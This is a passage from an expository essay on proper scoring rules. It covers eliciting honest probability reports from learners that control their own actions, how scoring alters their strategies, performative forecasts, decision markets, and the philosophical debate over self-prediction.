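To prevent this, the evaluator must ensure that the randomness behind the action is generated only after the learner has reported. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem that someone who receives a random sample over the internet normally cannot tell whether the provider drew it freshly or computed many samples earlier and chose a favourable one. In the paper's protocol, a quantum computer answers challenges derived from the latest block of a blockchain, a public ledger whose next entry is hard to predict. The provider must post the answers to the ledger within a time limit. The recipient uses the first set of answers posted after a time she has specified, so nobody can run the protocol several times and keep the best result.

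An evaluator can use the same ordering with much simpler equipment:

1. The learner commits to a procedure that turns a random number into an action.
2. The learner submits q, and the evaluator records the time.
3. The evaluator generates a random number that nobody could have known earlier, for example by rolling a die in public.
4. The procedure turns the number into an action, and the first result stands.
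5. The evaluator scores q against that action.

The learner with σ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) could roll a ten-sided die and take action A on 1 to 6, B on 7 to 9, and C on 10. If the evaluator could read this procedure, she would already know σ and would not need a score. The method is more useful when the learner is a program too complicated to read, but whose random number generator she can reset after it has reported.

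The learner can still exploit a loophole by flipping its coin before the first step and committing to a procedure that shows heads regardless of the die. *A Protocol for Generating Random Elements with their Probabilities* (2013) identifies the same limit in protocols where a prover helps another party sample from a distribution. No protocol can stop the prover from choosing a distribution at random and then behaving honestly for that distribution.

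The evaluator can greatly reduce the gain from this trick by asking for one report to cover a whole block of rounds. If the learner flips one coin and commits itself to heads for 100 rounds, its play changes, and the evaluator can see this in the record. If it instead flips 100 coins in advance, one for each round, its best single report is the share of heads among them, which raises its average Brier score from 0.50 to only 0.505. In general, planning n independent draws in advance gains the learner (1 − Σ σ(a)²)/n per round, compared with 1 − Σ σ(a)² when it can report separately on each. A block also suits a person who chooses her moves in her head, since her moves can't be tied to an outside die. The drawback is that σ has to stay the same throughout the block, which is hard for a learner that is still learning.

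The evaluator should also accept only one report for each draw or block. Waggoner warns that when a prediction market pays each forecaster for improving on the previous forecast, honesty is best only if each forecaster takes part once. Suppose a learner revises an initial forecast q₀ to q₁ and then to q₂, and receives the improvement in score each time. The two improvements add up to S(q₂, a) − S(q₀, a), which doesn't depend on q₁, so the learner can report anything in the first revision without changing its total.

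### The next action and the long run

A scoring rule applied to each action separately elicits the probability of the next action, which can differ from the action's long-run frequency. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (Chernov and Vovk, 2009) describes a protocol in which the forecaster announces a probability in every round before the outcome appears, and her score for the round depends on that one outcome. A player who strictly alternates heads and tails shows heads half the time, but her next move is always certain. A player who drifts from 90% heads to 30% heads at a steady rate shows heads in about 60% of rounds, although she plays a 60/40 mixture only briefly.

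The wording of the question therefore matters. Healy contrasts asking what fraction of opponents cooperated with asking how likely it is that a randomly chosen opponent cooperated. The second question calls for one probability. The first is about a quantity that could lie anywhere between zero and one, so a full answer would be a distribution over all the possible fractions. The same is true of a learner's own play. If it shows heads with probability 0.6 in each of ten independent rounds, it will show heads exactly six times with probability

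210 × 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.25.

The frequency of heads over ten rounds will differ from a perfectly accurate report three times out of four. The evaluator should ask for the chance that the next action is heads and treat the frequency as evidence about that chance.

### How many draws it takes

Suppose a learner reports that it shows heads 70% of the time, and the evaluator suspects that the true figure is 60%. She watches n independent draws and concludes that the figure is 70% if heads makes up more than 65% of them, and 60% otherwise. If the truth is 60%, she goes wrong with probability

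Σ C(n, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum runs over every number of heads k above 0.65n and C(n, k) is the number of ways to arrange k heads among n draws. A similar sum gives her chance of error if the truth is 70%.

| Draws | Heads needed to conclude 70% | Chance of error if the truth is 60% | Chance of error if the truth is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 25% | 39% |
| 50 | 33 | 24% | 22% |
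| 100 | 66 | 13% | 16% |
| 250 | 163 | 5% | 4% |
| 500 | 326 | 1% | 1% |

She needs roughly 250 draws to keep both errors near 5%. A normal approximation gives almost the same answer. The expected numbers of heads are 0.6n and 0.7n, with standard deviations of √(0.24n) and √(0.21n). For each error to be 5%, the gap between the expected numbers has to cover 1.645 of each standard deviation:

0.1n = 1.645 × (√(0.24n) + √(0.21n)),

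which gives n ≈ 243.

The third column also shows how often a false report outscores an honest one by chance. Under the Brier score, a learner whose true probability of heads is 60% loses an average of 0.02 a round by reporting 70%. But the false report scores better whenever more than 65% of the draws are heads, which happens 13% of the time over 100 rounds. A learner that has to estimate its own probabilities from its past actions faces the same sampling error as the evaluator.

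Finer distinctions quickly become impractical, because the number of draws needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. Telling 60% from 61% with the same reliability would take about 26,000 draws, all from a learner that never changed its strategy.

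## Checking whether the payment changes the strategy

Few learners have a strategy as fixed as that of the learner in the previous section. A player of matching pennies can change how often she shows heads, and an evaluator who offers to score her report gives her a new reason to do so. To see how strong that reason is, suppose the learner chooses its strategy σ and its report q together.

### Why a scored learner stops mixing

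The learner's expected total is still its average earnings plus λ times its expected score. Whichever σ it picks, its best report is σ itself. The learner can therefore plan on being honest and look for the strategy that maximizes

Σ σ(a) v(a) + λ G(σ),

where G(σ) is the expected score of an honest report.

The earnings are linear in σ, so a mixture earns the weighted average of what its actions earn. G is strictly convex, so a mixture scores strictly less than the weighted average of what its actions would score as pure strategies. For any σ that mixes, adding the two gives

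Σ σ(a) v(a) + λ G(σ) < Σ σ(a) [v(a) + λ G(e_a)],

where e_a is the pure strategy of always taking action a. The right-hand side is an average over actions, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. So at least one pure strategy, honestly reported, earns more than the mixture. A learner that maximizes its expected total will never choose to mix while an evaluator is scoring it, however small the stake.

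The payment's effect is clearest in matching pennies against a 50/50 opponent, because Even's expected earnings from the game are zero whatever she plays. Under the Brier score, an honest report adds 0.50λ if she mixes evenly and λ if she plays either pure strategy. If λ is one cent, she gains half a cent a round by switching from the even mixture to a pure strategy.

Even doesn't have to work this out in advance, because she can reach a pure strategy in two small steps, each of which raises her expected payment. Suppose she mixes 60/40 and reports it honestly. The Brier score then pays 0.68 after heads and 0.28 after tails, so once her report is in, she would rather show heads every time. If she does that, a report of 60% is no longer accurate, and reporting 100% pays better.

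She may still want to be unpredictable to Odd. If he doesn't see her reports, the private coin from the previous section lets her collect λ in every round while he still faces a 50/50 player.

### A worker who forecasts her own day

The photographer who forecasts whether she will work by day or by night has ordinary earnings that give her incentives in conflict with the score. In the example by Oka and colleagues, she earns 10 for a daytime photograph in sun, 8 for a night photograph in rain, and 5 at either time under cloud. She earns nothing for a night photograph in sun or a daytime photograph in rain. The chances of sun, cloud and rain are 70%, 20% and 10%. The client scores her forecast with the spherical rule, scaled so that a confident and correct forecast pays either 5 or 10.

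| Plan | Chance of working by day | Expected earnings | Expected total, top score 5 | Expected total, top score 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin if cloudy, night if rainy | 80% | 8.8 | 12.92 | 17.05 |
| Day if cloudy, night if rainy | 90% | 8.8 | 13.33 | 17.86 |
| Day in any weather | 100% | 8.0 | 13.00 | 18.00 |

With a top score of 5, she stops flipping the coin, which costs her nothing because day and night earn the same under cloud. With a top score of 10, she also works by day in the rain and gives up 8 each time it rains. She starts doing this at a top score of about 8.5. Her report is honest throughout. With a top score of 5, it is also still a real forecast, because the remaining 10% chance of night work comes from the weather, which she can't control.

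Oka and colleagues prove that, in general, the best plan never needs a coin flip, whatever the weather. They also show that the earnings a worker gives up can't exceed the largest possible score. The same reasoning gives a tighter limit. She gives up earnings only if she gains at least as much in score, so she gives up at most the difference between the honest scores of her new and old plans. In the example, she gives up 0.8 on average to gain 0.94.

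They also turn Even's back-and-forth into a procedure. The worker starts from any forecast, finds the best action in each kind of weather given what that forecast will pay, changes the forecast to match, and repeats. Each round raises her expected total, so the procedure always ends, with an honest forecast of a plan without coin flips. In simulations with randomly drawn earnings, it took about two rounds on average and reached more than 92% of the best possible total. A learner that adjusts by trial and error might follow a similar path. As the researchers raised the payment, the workers' forecasts gave positive probability to fewer actions. When an unforeseen situation then arose, the workers were more likely to stick to one of those actions.

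The client in this example partly wants the payment to change the worker's strategy. He is trying to plan ahead, and a worker who becomes more predictable to earn her score is useful to him. *Predicting your own effort*, by Bacon, Chen and colleagues, studies a similar relationship, in which a worker has information about when a task will be finished and also affects that date by how hard she works. The client's payment scheme would work against an evaluator who wants to know how someone behaves when nobody is paying for forecasts.

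### Why no strictly proper rule is neutral

She might hope to find a strictly proper rule without this side effect. None exists, as long as the payment depends only on the report and the action and honesty is strictly best for every σ. This is a consequence of the characterization theorem, and the part needed here has a short proof. Take any two different strategies, σ₁ and σ₂, and let m be the strategy halfway between them. The expected score of a given report is linear in the true strategy, so a learner that plays m and reports m expects the average of what that report would score under σ₁ and under σ₂. Under either of those strategies, though, an honest report would score more than m. Therefore

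G(m) = ½ S(m; σ₁) + ½ S(m; σ₂) < ½ G(σ₁) + ½ G(σ₂).

At least one of σ₁ and σ₂ must then pay more than m when the learner reports honestly. A neutral payment would have to make all three equal.

Two possible corrections fail to make the payment neutral between strategies. The evaluator could add a bonus or a charge for each action, but this only adds a linear term to G, which stays curved. She could instead deduct G(q), the expected score of an honest report q, so that honest learners expect zero whatever they play. But this removes the part of the payment that made honesty worthwhile. With the Brier score, the payment becomes 2q(a) minus twice the sum of the squared reported probabilities. A learner that shows heads 70% of the time now does best to report 60%, which earns it 0.04 on average instead of the zero it would expect from an honest report. The payment also still favors some strategies,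 since a learner that always shows heads can report 75% and earn 0.25.

Giving up strictness over part of the range doesn't help either. If G is flat between 40% and 60% heads, the payment gives the learner no reason to change strategy within that range, but a learner at 45% can report 55% without lowering their expected payment. Lowering the stake reduces the incentive to report truthfully and the incentive to change strategy in the same proportion. Under the Brier score, a learner at 50/50 loses 0.02λ by reporting 60% and gains 0.50λ by switching to a pure strategy, so the gain is 25 times the loss at any stake.

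Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) come closest to stating this limit in print, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They study forecasts that influence the events they describe, and call a forecast a fixed point if it is accurate once the forecaster has made it. There can be several fixed points. For example, 10%, 60% and 90% might each be the correct probability if announced. They prove that under any strictly proper rule, a fixed point that is a weighted average of other fixed points never has the highest expected score, so the forecaster in this example would never prefer 60%. A learner that can play any strategy it reports is an extreme case, because every report is a fixed point and only the pure strategies aren't averages of others.

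*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) contains the same extreme case. In one of its models, a forecast of p̂ moves the probability of an event from p to αp̂ + (1 − α)p. When α is 1, the probability becomes p̂. The paper concludes that, in its models, strictly proper rules fail to deter experts from manipulating the outcome.

Hudson (2025) makes the broader claim in *Joint Scoring Rules* that all strictly proper rules give higher expected scores when the distribution of outcomes is more extreme. This is true of the Brier, logarithmic and spherical rules if "more extreme" means further from 50/50, but it isn't true of every rule. MacKay's earthquake rule gives a forecast of q a score of 1 − q, plus ln q if the earthquake happens. Under this rule, an honest forecaster's expected score is 0.15 when the chance of an earthquake is 50% and almost zero when it is 99%. Only a weaker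 claim holds for every strictly proper rule, which is that an honest forecaster's expected score is lower for a mixture of distributions than for at least one of the distributions in it.

The difference matters to an evaluator who can't make the payment neutral but can choose which way it distorts the strategy. A forecaster paid under the earthquake rule never gains by making the earthquake more likely. If the same rule is applied to a harmful action, the learner has a reason to take that action less often. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, characterize all the proper scoring rules that are safe in this way. They are concerned with cases such as an in-house prediction market on whether a product will ship, which could reward an employee for sabotage. With n forecasters, a safe mechanism may have to pay out on the order of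 n times as much as an unsafe one.

### Learners that mix by softmax

So far we have assumed that the learner always takes the best option, however small its advantage. In many models of learning, better actions are more likely but worse ones still occur. A common version is softmax, which makes the probability of each action proportional to e^(v(a)/τ), where τ is the temperature. At a high temperature the learner chooses almost evenly among the actions, and at a temperature near zero it almost always takes the best one.

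The same mixture also solves a maximization problem. Let H(σ) = −Σ σ(a) ln σ(a), the entropy of σ, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability. A learner that maximizes

Σ σ(a) v(a) + τ H(σ)

will shift probability between actions until v(a) − τ ln σ(a) is the same for all of them, and this condition gives the softmax formula. So a softmax learner behaves as if it put a value on variety, with τ as the price.

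Now add the logarithmic score. Its honest expected score is Σ σ(a) ln σ(a), which is −H(σ), so the learner's objective becomes

Σ σ(a) v(a) + (τ − λ) H(σ).

The learner still mixes by softmax, but a stake of λ lowers the temperature from τ to τ − λ. Suppose two actions earn 1 and 0, and τ = 1.

| Stake λ | Temperature τ − λ | Probability of the first action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.731 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.733 |
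| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.752 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.881 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | above 0.999 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

For small stakes the probability rises by about 0.2λ, so at λ = 0.01 an honest report differs from the learner's unscored probability by 0.002. By the method of the previous section, an observer would need over half a million draws to distinguish the scored probability from the unscored one. At λ = 0.5 the distortion is larger than most errors the evaluator would worry about, and at λ = 1 the learner stops mixing.

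The result is the same if the learner doesn't value variety and just applies the softmax formula to each action's current payoff, including the score. Suppose the stake is 0.5 and the learner starts by playing the first action with probability 0.731 and reporting that. The logarithmic score is higher after the first action than after the second by ln(0.731/0.269) = 1. Multiplied by the stake, this raises the first action's total advantage from 1 to 1.5, and softmax then gives a probability of 0.818. Reporting 0.818 raises the advantage to 1.75 and the probability to 0.852. The probability keeps rising in shrinking steps and settles at 0.881, as in the table. With a stake of 1 or more, the advantage grows without limit.

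The choice of scoring rule makes some difference. With two actions, the Brier and logarithmic rules have the same curvature at 50/50, so using the same λ for both gives a fair comparison near that point. Under the Brier score, the first action's probability is 0.844 at λ = 0.5 and 0.941 at λ = 1. The learner never stops mixing completely, because as this probability approaches 1, the marginal gain in Brier score stays finite while a softmax learner's marginal loss from reduced variety grows without limit.

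How far a given stake moves a learner therefore depends on what it would give up by mixing less. A payoff maximizer that is indifferent between two actions gives up nothing, so at any stake above zero it switches from 50/50 to playing one action all the time. A softmax learner whose two actions earn the same stays at 50/50 at every stake below τ. The evaluator seldom knows which kind of learner she has, but she can get some idea by scoring it at two different stakes. If its honest reports are 0.752 at a stake of 0.1 and 0.777 at 0.2, the payment is affecting its play. If she has good reason to think it uses softmax, she can also calculate from these reports that the probability would be 0.731 at a stake of zero.

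### When the payment changes nothing

A payoff maximizer plays as it would without the score when one action earns strictly more than the others and the rule is symmetric between actions, meaning that it gives the same score for a certain and correct report whichever action the learner takes. The Brier, logarithmic and spherical rules are all symmetric in this sense. The score then adds the same amount to the payoff of every pure strategy, so their ranking does not change.

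For example, suppose that Even's opponent shows heads 40% of the time. Even earns 0.20 a round from tails and loses 0.20 from heads. With the Brier score, her totals are 0.20 + λ for tails and −0.20 + λ for heads, so she shows tails every time at any stake, as she would without the payment. Her report of "tails, 100%" is accurate, but the evaluator could have guessed it after watching a few rounds.

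That is a limitation, because a payoff maximizer whose earnings are linear in σ mixes only when its best actions tie, and any positive stake breaks such a tie in favor of a pure strategy. The score therefore leaves this learner's strategy unchanged only when that strategy is already pure.

Under an asymmetric rule, the evaluator loses even this assurance. The earthquake rule pays λ to a learner that correctly reports it never takes an action, and nothing to one that correctly reports it always does. If the action earns 0.30 more than the alternative, a stake λ above 0.30 is enough to make the learner stop taking the action.

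A mixture can stay the same under the payment when the learner loses something by becoming predictable. Suppose that Odd quickly notices any bias in Even's play and exploits it fully, so that Even loses 0.40 a round at 70% heads and 1 a round if she always shows heads. Her total is 0.50λ at 50/50 and λ − 1 with a pure strategy, and any mixture in between earns less than at least one of these. As long as λ is below 2, she plays exactly 50/50 and reports it. Her earnings are no longer linear in σ, so the convexity argument doesn't apply. But the evaluator still has to rule out the private coin, which would earn Even the full λ without exposing her to Odd.

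### Can an agent bet on its own choices?

Philosophers met much the same difficulty with betting. Traditionally, they measured how strongly someone believes an event will happen by the highest price she would pay for a bet that returns $1 if it does. Seidenfeld (2021), in *Some strategic aspects of forecasting with strictly proper scoring rules*, recounts that Bruno de Finetti, a founder of subjective probability, first used such prices and then turned to Brier-scored forecasts from about 1960. He worried that a bookmaker might quote strategically. If she thinks an event is 40% likely and expects her customer to think it is 60% likely, she can sell him the bet for 50 cents and expect to make more than she would at her own fair price of 40 cents.

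A scoring rule removes the customer, but it doesn't remove every strategic choice. In Seidenfeld's example, the exchange rate between dollars and euros depends on which of three events happens. A forecaster values the two currencies equally on average, yet her fair prices for bets on the three events are 1/3 each in dollars and 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 in euros. Her total expected Brier penalty is 2/3 of a dollar or 11/18 of a euro, so although she can't control the events, she chooses to be scored in euros, where her forecasts are less even.

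Isaac Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) is about events that the person does control. Suppose Even prefers tails, and a stranger offers her a bet that returns $1 if she shows tails. She can profit at any price below $1 by buying the bet and then showing tails, so her betting rate for tails is 1. If that rate measured her belief, she would be certain that she will show tails. Levi holds that an option is open to a person only if she regards it as a serious possibility that she will take it, so heads would not be open to her. The same reasoning applies to every decision, so a rational person's only options would be the ones she should choose, and a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out.

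Levi avoids the problem by denying that she should have such probabilities. He argues that a person shouldn't assign probabilities to her own options while deliberating about what to do, a thesis now known as "deliberation crowds out prediction." Wolfgang Spohn had defended a similar view in 1977, arguing that these probabilities play no useful role in deciding. Levi agrees that they can't be used to calculate the expected value of one's options, and he calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" as far as deliberation is concerned, but he doesn't claim that having them is impossible or incoherent.

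His betting argument and the convexity argument are related, because a scoring rule is a bundle of bets. With the Brier score, a learner that reports no chance of heads receives −1 if heads follows and 1 if tails follows. Raising the report to q is equivalent to buying small bets on heads at every price from 0 to q. A bet at price t gains 1 − t after heads and loses t after tails. The full set of bets totals four units, spread evenly over prices from 0 to 1. A forecaster who believes heads has a 70% chance buys the bets priced below 0.7. A learner that controls its own action either buys all the bets and shows heads or buys none and shows tails.

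Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, disputes the thesis. As Levi quotes him, he objects that being prepared to buy a bet and perform the action together doesn't imply being prepared to buy the bet by itself. A person who has any doubt about whether she would follow through might well refuse the bet by itself. On this view, her true betting rate is the one for the bet alone. Levi replies that she can't have such doubt in this case, since she can simply choose to buy the bet and show tails. If she can choose only whether to accept the bet, and not which action to perform, she isn't deliberating about the action.

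Rabinowicz also objects that in a tie, which is Even's situation against a 50/50 opponent, Levi's argument seems to make her certain of heads and equally certain of tails. Levi answers that this would be incoherent, and that a tie settles only the price of a bet that she will take one of her best options. This answer protects his argument, but it does not help an evaluator who wants to measure a mixture. If the stranger offers Even a single bet, on heads or on tails, she can make it win, so the price she is willing to pay does not indicate how often she would have shown that side.

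*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) lists James Joyce and Alan Hájek among the thesis's critics. Both hold that a person can treat an action as a live option and also assign a probability to taking it. Joyce addressed Levi's position in a 2002 paper on causal decision theory. Levi thinks his thesis undermines causal decision theory, because the theory conflicts with its rivals in problems where the person must assign probabilities to her own choices. Hájek makes the most thorough attack in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), where he rebuts arguments from agency, from betting, from decision theory, and from the worry that choice would become vacuous. He then suggests several theoretical uses for such probabilities, which answers Spohn's charge of uselessness more directly than an attack on the betting argument could. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, admires his refutation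 of the individual arguments but thinks the matter is more complicated than he allows. *Heart of DARCness* defends a version of the thesis as valid and traces some of the apparent disagreement to terminology.

An evaluator can avoid much of this dispute, because Levi accepts that people may assign probabilities to their own actions when they are not deliberating about them. Both sides can therefore agree that a learner that has committed to a die but not yet rolled it has probabilities to report. The dispute affects the evaluator if she asks while the learner is still deliberating. On Levi's view, there is then no probability that the learner ought to report. On Hájek's view there can be one, but her offer to score it gives the learner, which is still free to choose its action, a reason to change that probability.

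## Checking who acts on the report

Other people often act on a report before the outcome is settled, but the argument for honest reports assumed that nobody does. An opponent may choose a reply to a stated mixture, depositors may react to a forecast about their bank, and a manager may pick a project because an expert spoke well of it.

### An opponent who believes the report

Suppose Even has to announce her chance of showing heads before each round, and Odd believes her. He wins when the pennies differ, so he shows tails if she announces more than 50% heads. Even can exploit this by announcing slightly more than 50% heads and then showing tails. The pennies match, so she wins, and her Brier score is barely below the 0.50 she would get by playing a 50-50 mixture and reporting it honestly.

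| Even's plan | Earnings from the game | Brier score | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 4 | Total at λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announce 50/50 and play it | 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Announce just over 50% heads, show tails | 1 | about 0.50 | 1.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Announce "always heads" and do it | −1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

The false report earns about 1 + 0.5λ and the honest pure strategy earns −1 + λ, so the false report is best when the stake λ is below 4 and the honest pure strategy is best when it is above 4. No stake elicits the honest mixture, because it earns 0.5λ, which is always at least 1 less than the better of the other two. No stake elicits any other honest mixture either, because Even's total from an honest report is convex between 50% and 100% heads and so is highest at one of those ends.

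Using a different scoring rule only changes the threshold. Under the logarithmic rule, the threshold is about 2.9 instead of 4, but announcing 51% still scores almost the same as announcing 50%, and Even still gains a full point from Odd's mistaken reply.

The result depends on Odd's gullibility. Now suppose that he knows how Even is paid and works out how she will play after each announcement. If she announces 70% heads, she earns 0.8λ more from the score by showing heads than by showing tails. In equilibrium, Odd shows tails just often enough to cancel that advantage, and Even shows heads and tails equally often, because he would exploit any bias. She breaks even in the game but expects a score of 0.42, because her announcement doesn't match her play. Announcing 50/50 would earn her 0.50. At any stake below 2, her best plan is to play 50/50 and announce it, as it was when Odd learned to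 exploit any bias in her play. An evaluator therefore needs to know both who will hear a report and how they will interpret it.

### Forecasts that change the odds

Even's announcement changed her opponent's move but left her free to choose her own. A performative report changes the probability of the very outcome it describes. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and whose readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast. If the newspaper announces a probability q, the probability becomes

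f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

As in the earlier example, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would prove accurate. But the newspaper maximizes its expected Brier score by overstating the danger with a forecast of 100%, which makes a run 94.6% likely and scores 0.89 on average. An accurate forecast of 10% or 90% would score 0.82 on average.

Calculus shows why accuracy loses. With two outcomes, a forecaster who announces q expects

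G(q) + G'(q)(f(q) − q),

which is the height of the tangent at q, read off at the probability that the announcement brings about. As q rises, this changes at the rate

G'(q) f'(q) − G''(q)(q − f(q)).

At an accurate forecast, q equals f(q), so the second term is zero. The first term is also zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or G is flat there. For the Brier score, G is flat only at 50%. At any other accurate forecast strictly between 0% and 100%, the forecaster can gain by changing her report slightly if the forecast has some influence there.

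Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that if the function f is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth and varied family, then with probability one, no accurate forecast that gives every outcome a positive probability also has the highest expected score. This holds even when the forecast's influence is weak enough that only one accurate forecast exists.

The same formula gives the size of the error. At the best-paid forecast the two terms balance, unless the forecast is at 0% or 100%, so

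q − f(q) = f'(q) · G'(q)/G''(q).

For the Brier score, the last factor is q − 1/2. Suppose each point added to the forecast moves the true probability by a fifth of a point, and the forecaster maximizes the expected score by reporting 80%. The true probability will be 74%, whereas a forecast of 72.5% would have been accurate. Stronger influence can make the result much worse. If each point moves the probability by half a point and the accurate forecast is 51%, the forecast with the highest expected score is 100%, and the true probability becomes 75.5%.

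Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five outcomes under the Brier score to see how large such errors typically are. They drew the forecast's influence at random 1,000 times and completed 948 of the runs. The average distance between the highest-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.100, about the same as wrongly moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. A quarter of the errors exceeded 0.138. The outcome probabilities in these toy models are a linear function of the forecast, so the results indicate how bad the distortion can be but don't predict it for any real audience.

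### Choosing a rule that limits the error

Under the formula, the error should shrink if the evaluator picks a G whose slope is small compared with its curvature everywhere. With two outcomes, she can use G'(q) = e^(Kq). The ratio of slope to curvature is then 1/K at every q, so the error is at most the strength of the forecast's influence divided by K. If she knows a limit on how strongly the forecast can move the outcome, she can make the error as small as she likes by choosing a large enough K.

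Limiting the error this way makes the incentive for accuracy very uneven across probabilities. If each percentage point of forecast can move the probability by half a point, K has to be 50 to keep the error within one point. The forecaster then loses about 4,200 times as much from a small misreport when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every proper rule with such a guarantee has this unevenness, and that it grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. They think it unrealistic to pay a human expert millions of dollars near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2, and expect that a model trained on such a rule might forecast poorly where the stakes are low.

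Under this rule, the forecaster also prefers some accurate forecasts to others. Since G rises throughout, she would choose the forecast near 90% for the bank. Under the mirror-image rule, where G falls throughout, she would choose the one near 10%, which is useful only if the evaluator knows in advance which outcome she prefers.

Even this remedy fails with three or more outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small in that case, and that when the forecast's influence is weak, the smallest error a rule can guarantee shrinks no faster than the influence does. Geometry helps explain the difference. The possible reports on three outcomes form a triangle, and G is a bowl above it. For the error bound to be small, the bowl must curve sharply relative to its slope in every direction, including along its contour lines. Each contour line would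 then have to bend in an arc too tight to extend across the triangle. With two outcomes, the reports lie on a line, so there are no contour lines and this obstacle doesn't arise.

Another approach is to punish lies directly. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* adds an audit to its models, with an expected fine that grows with the distance between the forecast and the original probability p. Under the drift model, in which the probability moves towards the forecast, experts paid by the Brier score still exaggerate, announcing a forecast further from 50% than p. Under a "reversion" model, an extreme forecast pulls the probability back towards 50%, as when supporters of a sure winner stay home on election day, and the bias is reversed.

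Larger fines shrink the distortion, but under any strictly proper rule they never remove it unless p is 0%, 50% or 100%. A tiny lie adds almost nothing to the expected fine, because the expected fine has zero slope at the truth, whereas the gain from influencing the outcome starts rising with the smallest lie. Paying the expert a flat fee and relying on the audit alone does work, because she then gains nothing by moving the odds. But the chance of a fine depends on how far her report is from p, so the auditor needs some way to learn about p. That is plausible if the auditor can inspect the program that generates a learner's actions, and much less so if she can only watch the learner play. It is also unclear, according to the paper, how to fine an algorithm.

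### Forecasts conditional on the response

Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. Suppose a health authority orders social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak exceeds 50%, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. Any forecast above 50% leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many, so every forecast is wrong. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, use a version of this example to argue that the forecaster should instead state the chance of an outbreak with distancing and the chance without it. A forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is accurate whatever the authority does.

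This works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the response, the response is observed, and nothing else influences both the response and the outcome. If the authority also reacts to private news about the virus, for example, the outbreaks that follow distancing will differ from those that distancing alone would produce. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if we know only which variables can influence which, these conditions are both necessary and sufficient to guarantee that an accurate forecast exists.

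Conditioning Even's announcement on Odd's move does not help, because her announcement is connected to her action by her own plan as well as by his reply. If the evaluator asked for her chance of heads given each of his moves, she could announce 51% for both and still show tails.

Even where the separation holds, an accurate forecast may not get the best score. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecaster who finds one road hard to predict and another easy. She announces a terrible traffic jam on the first road, so all the drivers take the second, where her accurate forecast scores well, and nobody tests her false forecast for the first.

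### Why untested advice can be false

The same problem arises whenever a decision maker uses a forecast to choose an action and observes only that action's result. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each possible action and the forecasts for actions not taken are cancelled. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that experts paid this way may profit from lying.

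Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, illustrate this with a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever seems more likely to make a profit. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The company pays him according to how much he improves the Brier score of the current forecast for the project it chooses.

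If the expert tells the truth, the company picks wind, where he has improved nothing, and he expects to earn zero. If he also claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company picks solar, the worse project, and his correction there earns him 2/9 on average.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no payment can make complete honesty strictly best if the decision maker always picks a single action with certainty. Chen and colleagues extend this to markets with many experts, where the decision maker must give every action a positive probability whatever the forecasts are. The proof uses two hypothetical experts who disagree only about one action. If the decision maker will certainly not take that action, any given report has the same expected payment for both experts. The same report is then best for both, even though their honest reports differ.

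Mixing makes honesty possible, but the decision maker must also adjust the payments. If she takes action a with probability R(a), she multiplies its score by 1/R(a). The probability and the multiplier cancel, so the expert expects the same total as if she tested every action and paid the ordinary score for each. He can no longer gain by steering her choice. In the example, honesty now earns him 2/9 from solar whichever project the company favors. Lying about wind costs him 0.32, leaving him with an expected loss of about 0.10. Chen and colleagues compare the scheme to a busy teaching assistant who grades one random question from each exam. Students have reason to prepare evenly if any question might be graded and those less likely to be graded count for more.

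The probability of a bad action can be as small as the decision maker likes. If the company builds solar only 1% of the time, it gives up very little profit on average. But it then has to multiply the solar score by 100, so the expert wins or loses about 67 in those rare cases, instead of 2/3. The company must also be willing to make an investment it now believes is worse. If the expert doubts that it will, he loses his incentive to be honest about solar.

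With only one expert, the decision maker has slightly more freedom because she can rule out an action after certain forecasts. Chen and colleagues show that this helps little in practice, since every such forecast has another arbitrarily close to it after which she must be ready to take every action.

### Asking for a recommendation

A company that is unwilling to gamble could ask a single expert only to recommend a project, follow his advice, and pay him a share of the profit. He then wants the project that is best for the company, and the company never has to take an action it believes is inferior.

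A Brier score for the outcome would be a poor way to also get an honest account of the recommended project. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe an example in *Decision Scoring Rules* with a good action that leads to any of m outcomes with equal probability and a bad action that always leads to the same poor outcome. An honest forecast scores 1/m for the good action and 1 for the bad one, so the expert recommends the bad action.

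They prove that if a payment always makes an honest recommendation best for the expert, the only feature of the recommended action's outcomes it can strictly reward him for reporting honestly is their expected utility to the decision maker. Suppose two actions have the same expected utility, but the expert earns a little more by honestly forecasting the more predictable one. If the other action became very slightly better, he would still recommend the predictable one, even though it was now the worse choice. To prevent this, the payment must give an honest expert the same expected score for any two actions with equal expected utility.

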